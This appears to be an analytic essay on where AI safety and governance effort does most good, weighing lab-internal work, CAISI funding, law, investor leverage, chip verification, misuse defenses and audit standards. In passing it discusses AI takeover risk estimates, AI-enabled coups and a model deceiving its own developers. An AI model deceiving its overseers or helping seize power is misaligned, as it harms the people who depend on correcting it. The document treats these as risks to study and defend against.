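Some projects are possible only for a few years. Suppose a researcher has time for one project before 2029 and one after. By 2029 the lab's own AI systems will do the inside project, so the researcher can only do it first. The testing method can wait, though its value will fall from 6 to 5. Doing the inside project first yields 5.9 + 5 = 10.9. Doing the testing method first yields 6 plus the value of a lesser project, say 3, for a total of 9. The inside project should come first whenever labs have more than a one in four chance of leading, even though the testing method scores slightly higher here.

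Waiting can be better if the early signs are reliable. Suppose that in two years everyone will know whether labs lead, and that the delay reduces every project's value by a fifth. At even odds, a funder who waits gets either 8 or 4.8, an average of 6.4, compared with 6 for choosing now. If each project loses more than a quarter of its value, choosing now is better. Funders can wait more easily than researchers, who cannot save their working years for later.

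### Real kinds of effort, by whom they depend on

| Kind of effort | Who has to cooperate | Where it does most good | When the chance may close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work inside labs | one lab's managers | few builders, no lawful stop | when AI can replace the researchers |
| Technical staff in government | Congress and the White House | few builders, lawful stop | before an agency writes its rules |
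| Law and litigation | legislators or judges | few builders | before a crisis produces a hurried law |
| Investors' conditions | an investor, and a lab that needs money | few builders, no lawful stop | before a funding round or stock listing |
| Chip-based verification | chipmakers and at least two governments | few builders, lawful stop | before the chips ship |
| Defenses against misuse | software makers, hospitals, DNA suppliers | every world, most of all with dozens of builders | a few months after each closed model |
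| Shared test standards | testers, and somebody who acts on the results | every world | no clear date |

The case for working inside labs is that labs neglect safety measures they already know about. *The current bottleneck is political will* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who thinks about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove much of the risk from AI systems with the wrong goals. He has also become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will adopt. The post cites SaferAI's risk management ratings, in which Anthropic scores highest at 35 percent and a company that copied every rival's best practices would score 59 percent. New staff could help close the gap between 35 and 59, but only if managers let them. The remaining 41 points would require practices that no rated company has.

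The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that officials cannot make good decisions about frontier AI without their own experts. It put the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at about $15 million, including a loan. Congress had appropriated $10 million of that, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The institute estimated that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its work and $84 million for all of it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year, while proposing to cut its parent agency, NIST, from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

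IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $28 million could pay for at most 80 people, with nothing left for compute. Anthropic earns that much in under four hours. Britain planned to spend £66 million on its AI Security Institute and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, according to its science department, DSIT. More staff at CAISI would improve what officials know, but if the White House decides what the center may publish, the public and the courts would gain nothing they could use.

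**Law and litigation.** *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear controls, the boards that approve medical research, and export controls. It concludes that a veto works when it applies to a particular decision, binds the people making that decision, and carries automatic penalties, and that voluntary frameworks consistently fail to restrain motivated actors. This favors work on statutes over work on pledges, though the three cases were chosen as partial successes and so cannot show how often binding rules fail.

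*The current bottleneck is political will*, a post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, who admits an interest in the conclusion, argues that persuading policymakers matters more than further research. It cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from about 45 percent with roughly today's level of effort to about 7 percent with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since lowered the estimated benefit. By the summer of 2026, about 40 members of Congress, or 7 percent, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control.

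The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that early laws could lock in a bad system run by an incompetent government. The post argues that this risk is small compared with a takeover risk of about 50 percent, but someone who puts takeover risk at 2 percent has good reason to side with Ball.

**Investors' conditions.** Rosenbacke and colleagues want pension funds and asset managers to ask every lab who can stop a release, publish which labs answered, and vote accordingly. These funds also own shares in many of the companies that use AI, so they lose money when a model repeats the same mistake a million times. Public shareholders at Anthropic and Meta cannot outvote the founders, so this approach works better with lenders or with a lab that is about to raise money. OpenAI's planned stock listing is probably the best opportunity in the next few years.

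**Chip-based verification.** Rival governments could check each other's AI development by inspecting data centers or by using chips that record how they are used. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes verification methods for a pause treaty as vital in some futures and irrelevant in others. If such work were worth 30 with a treaty and nothing without one, its expected value would exceed that of the testing method when a treaty was more than 20 percent likely. According to the post, the two presidents probably would not agree, because both are old and a long pause could delay medicine that might extend their lives. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Calculations are harder to count than missiles, so the technical work would have to start well before any treaty.

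**Defenses against misuse.** Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen every order for dangerous sequences. Screening works regardless of who builds the models, because an attacker would still need the physical material. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions the idea, but *The current bottleneck is political will* criticizes the continued lack of a mandate. Software defenders have four to seven months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones, but they can use that time only if they get early access to the closed models and have enough people to fix the flaws those models find.

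**Shared test standards.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from labs that opt in, and assign each lab an auditor, so labs could no longer choose their own. The memo argues for private auditors on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would itself be federal, so the same political pressure could reach it, and a lab could avoid a strict auditor by not opting in. Standards shared by several governments and large customers would be harder for any one of them to weaken.

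### Three measures that one party could start alone

Several of these efforts depend on someone else's agreement. *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes three measures intended to work without it.

The first measure is to make a named person responsible for every consequential decision and to record, before anyone acts on it, who gave the evidence, who objected and who decided. Each running AI agent would also need a named owner and an expiry date. The second is to place a supervisor inside each lab whom the lab does not pay and cannot dismiss, with authority to stop a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. The third is to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

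| Measure | What a lab can do alone | What needs somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | keep the record and publish a summary | a review with consequences if the lab ignored a warning |
| Supervisor | publish who can stop what, and who can overrule them | a contract that gives an outsider the stop, and later a law |
| Two clocks | publish both times, and what must be complete before the next step | an outsider who keeps the clocks, and a pause that binds rivals too |

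A lab can mostly take only two of these steps alone, the record and the clocks. For the supervisor, a lab acting alone can only publish a list of who holds which power. OpenAI could fill in much of that list today because its foundation's safety committee can halt a release, though the foundation is not an outside body.

The clocks could reveal that reviews are falling behind. In an invented example, a lab builds a new model every 45 days and one team needs 75 days to check each, so after four models the team has had 180 days to do 300 days of work. The paper calls unresolved findings that carry over to the next model "review debt." It warns that the clocks cannot show whether a model is safe, since a long review can still be bad. A lab could also hire a second team, or start the building clock late.

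The paper claims that publication gives rivals information about governance but not about capability. This claim is weakest for the clocks, because competitors would like to know how quickly a lab builds each generation. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about its pace for that reason. A lab could publish only the ratio of the two times, which would hide its pace but still show a growing backlog.

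The historical support is suggestive at best. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from Roman vetoes to stock exchange circuit breakers, and finds that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted. Three researchers who work on decision-review tools make up most of the team, and they disclose their interest in that conclusion. They also chose the fifty, so the list leaves out rules that one party adopted and everyone else ignored. The best example is banking. Before any law required supervision, the New York clearing house examined its member banks and expelled those that failed the examination. But those banks had a reason to join, because a rumor about one could ruin the others.

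The paper acknowledges that labs have less reason to keep these records unless buyers, insurers or lenders ask for them. It also acknowledges that a lab can withdraw from a contract when a stop would be expensive, which is when the contract matters most. The first steps are still worth taking because they cost little and are useful in all four worlds. A licensing agency, a court, a lender or a hospital could each use a record of who ignored a warning. An open-weight developer can keep the record and the clocks too, though a supervisor could do nothing about copies already published.

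### Backing today's leaders or spreading the effort

The main dispute is whether to help whoever leads now. Supporters argue that the decisive years are near. *Foundational Beliefs* uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030. If that is right, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind will probably build it while Trump and Xi are in office, and helping an institution that becomes powerful in 2035 would be too late. Someone who accepts this should estimate who will lead when the important decisions are made, whether or not that actor still leads in 2036.

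Others fear that helping the leaders concentrates power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that many lab leaders are thoughtful but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system." *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that accelerating growth would make a small lead proportionally larger, even if the lag between models stayed fixed, and that the leader could then turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a coup using advanced AI would need far fewer conspirators than earlier coups did.

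A commenter on *When AI Builds Itself*, a forum post about an Anthropic Institute publication, argues that nobody should help Anthropic align its models, meaning make them pursue the intended goals, until the company gives a better answer about whom they will be aligned to. Otherwise, the commenter says, the likely result is permanent subjugation, which they consider as bad as death. Another participant replied that subjugation would be that bad under only the most sadistic rulers, perhaps one in a hundred.

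People who back the leading labs can fairly reply that refusing to help a lab does not make it less powerful, and may only make its models less safe. A model that deceives its own developers is dangerous to everyone, whoever runs the lab. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that spreading powerful abilities is not automatically safe either, and that concentration leads to catastrophe only if the means of correcting it also fail.

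The critics can answer that control of a lab may change hands after the safety work is done. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could easily stop a lab from moving abroad to escape its influence. If an official took control of the lab, a method that makes a model reliably obey its operators would also work for that official.

Much depends on this last point in the invented example. Suppose labs have a 70 percent chance of leading if the decisive years come before 2031 and a 49 percent chance if they come later, and that both timings are equally likely. Labs then have about a 60 percent chance of leading in the decisive years. The testing method scores 6. The inside project scores 6.8 if it is merely less useful when others take control, but 5.1 if it does harm in that case. If it does harm, it beats the testing method only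 when the chance of early decisive years is above about 84 percent. So people who agree about timelines can still reasonably disagree about joining a lab, because they differ on whether the work would do harm if others took control.

When it is uncertain who will hold leverage, the kind of safety work done inside a lab matters more than the choice of lab. Research on detecting deception keeps much of its value when control shifts, because a lab can publish it and outsiders can use it to check the lab. Work that only makes a model more useful to its owner, or that depends on the current managers staying in charge, does not. The chance that labs will hold the most leverage is close to one half and the estimates are rough, so most new effort should go to defenses, shared tests and the law. Publishable work inside labs should come first where the opportunity to do it will soon end.
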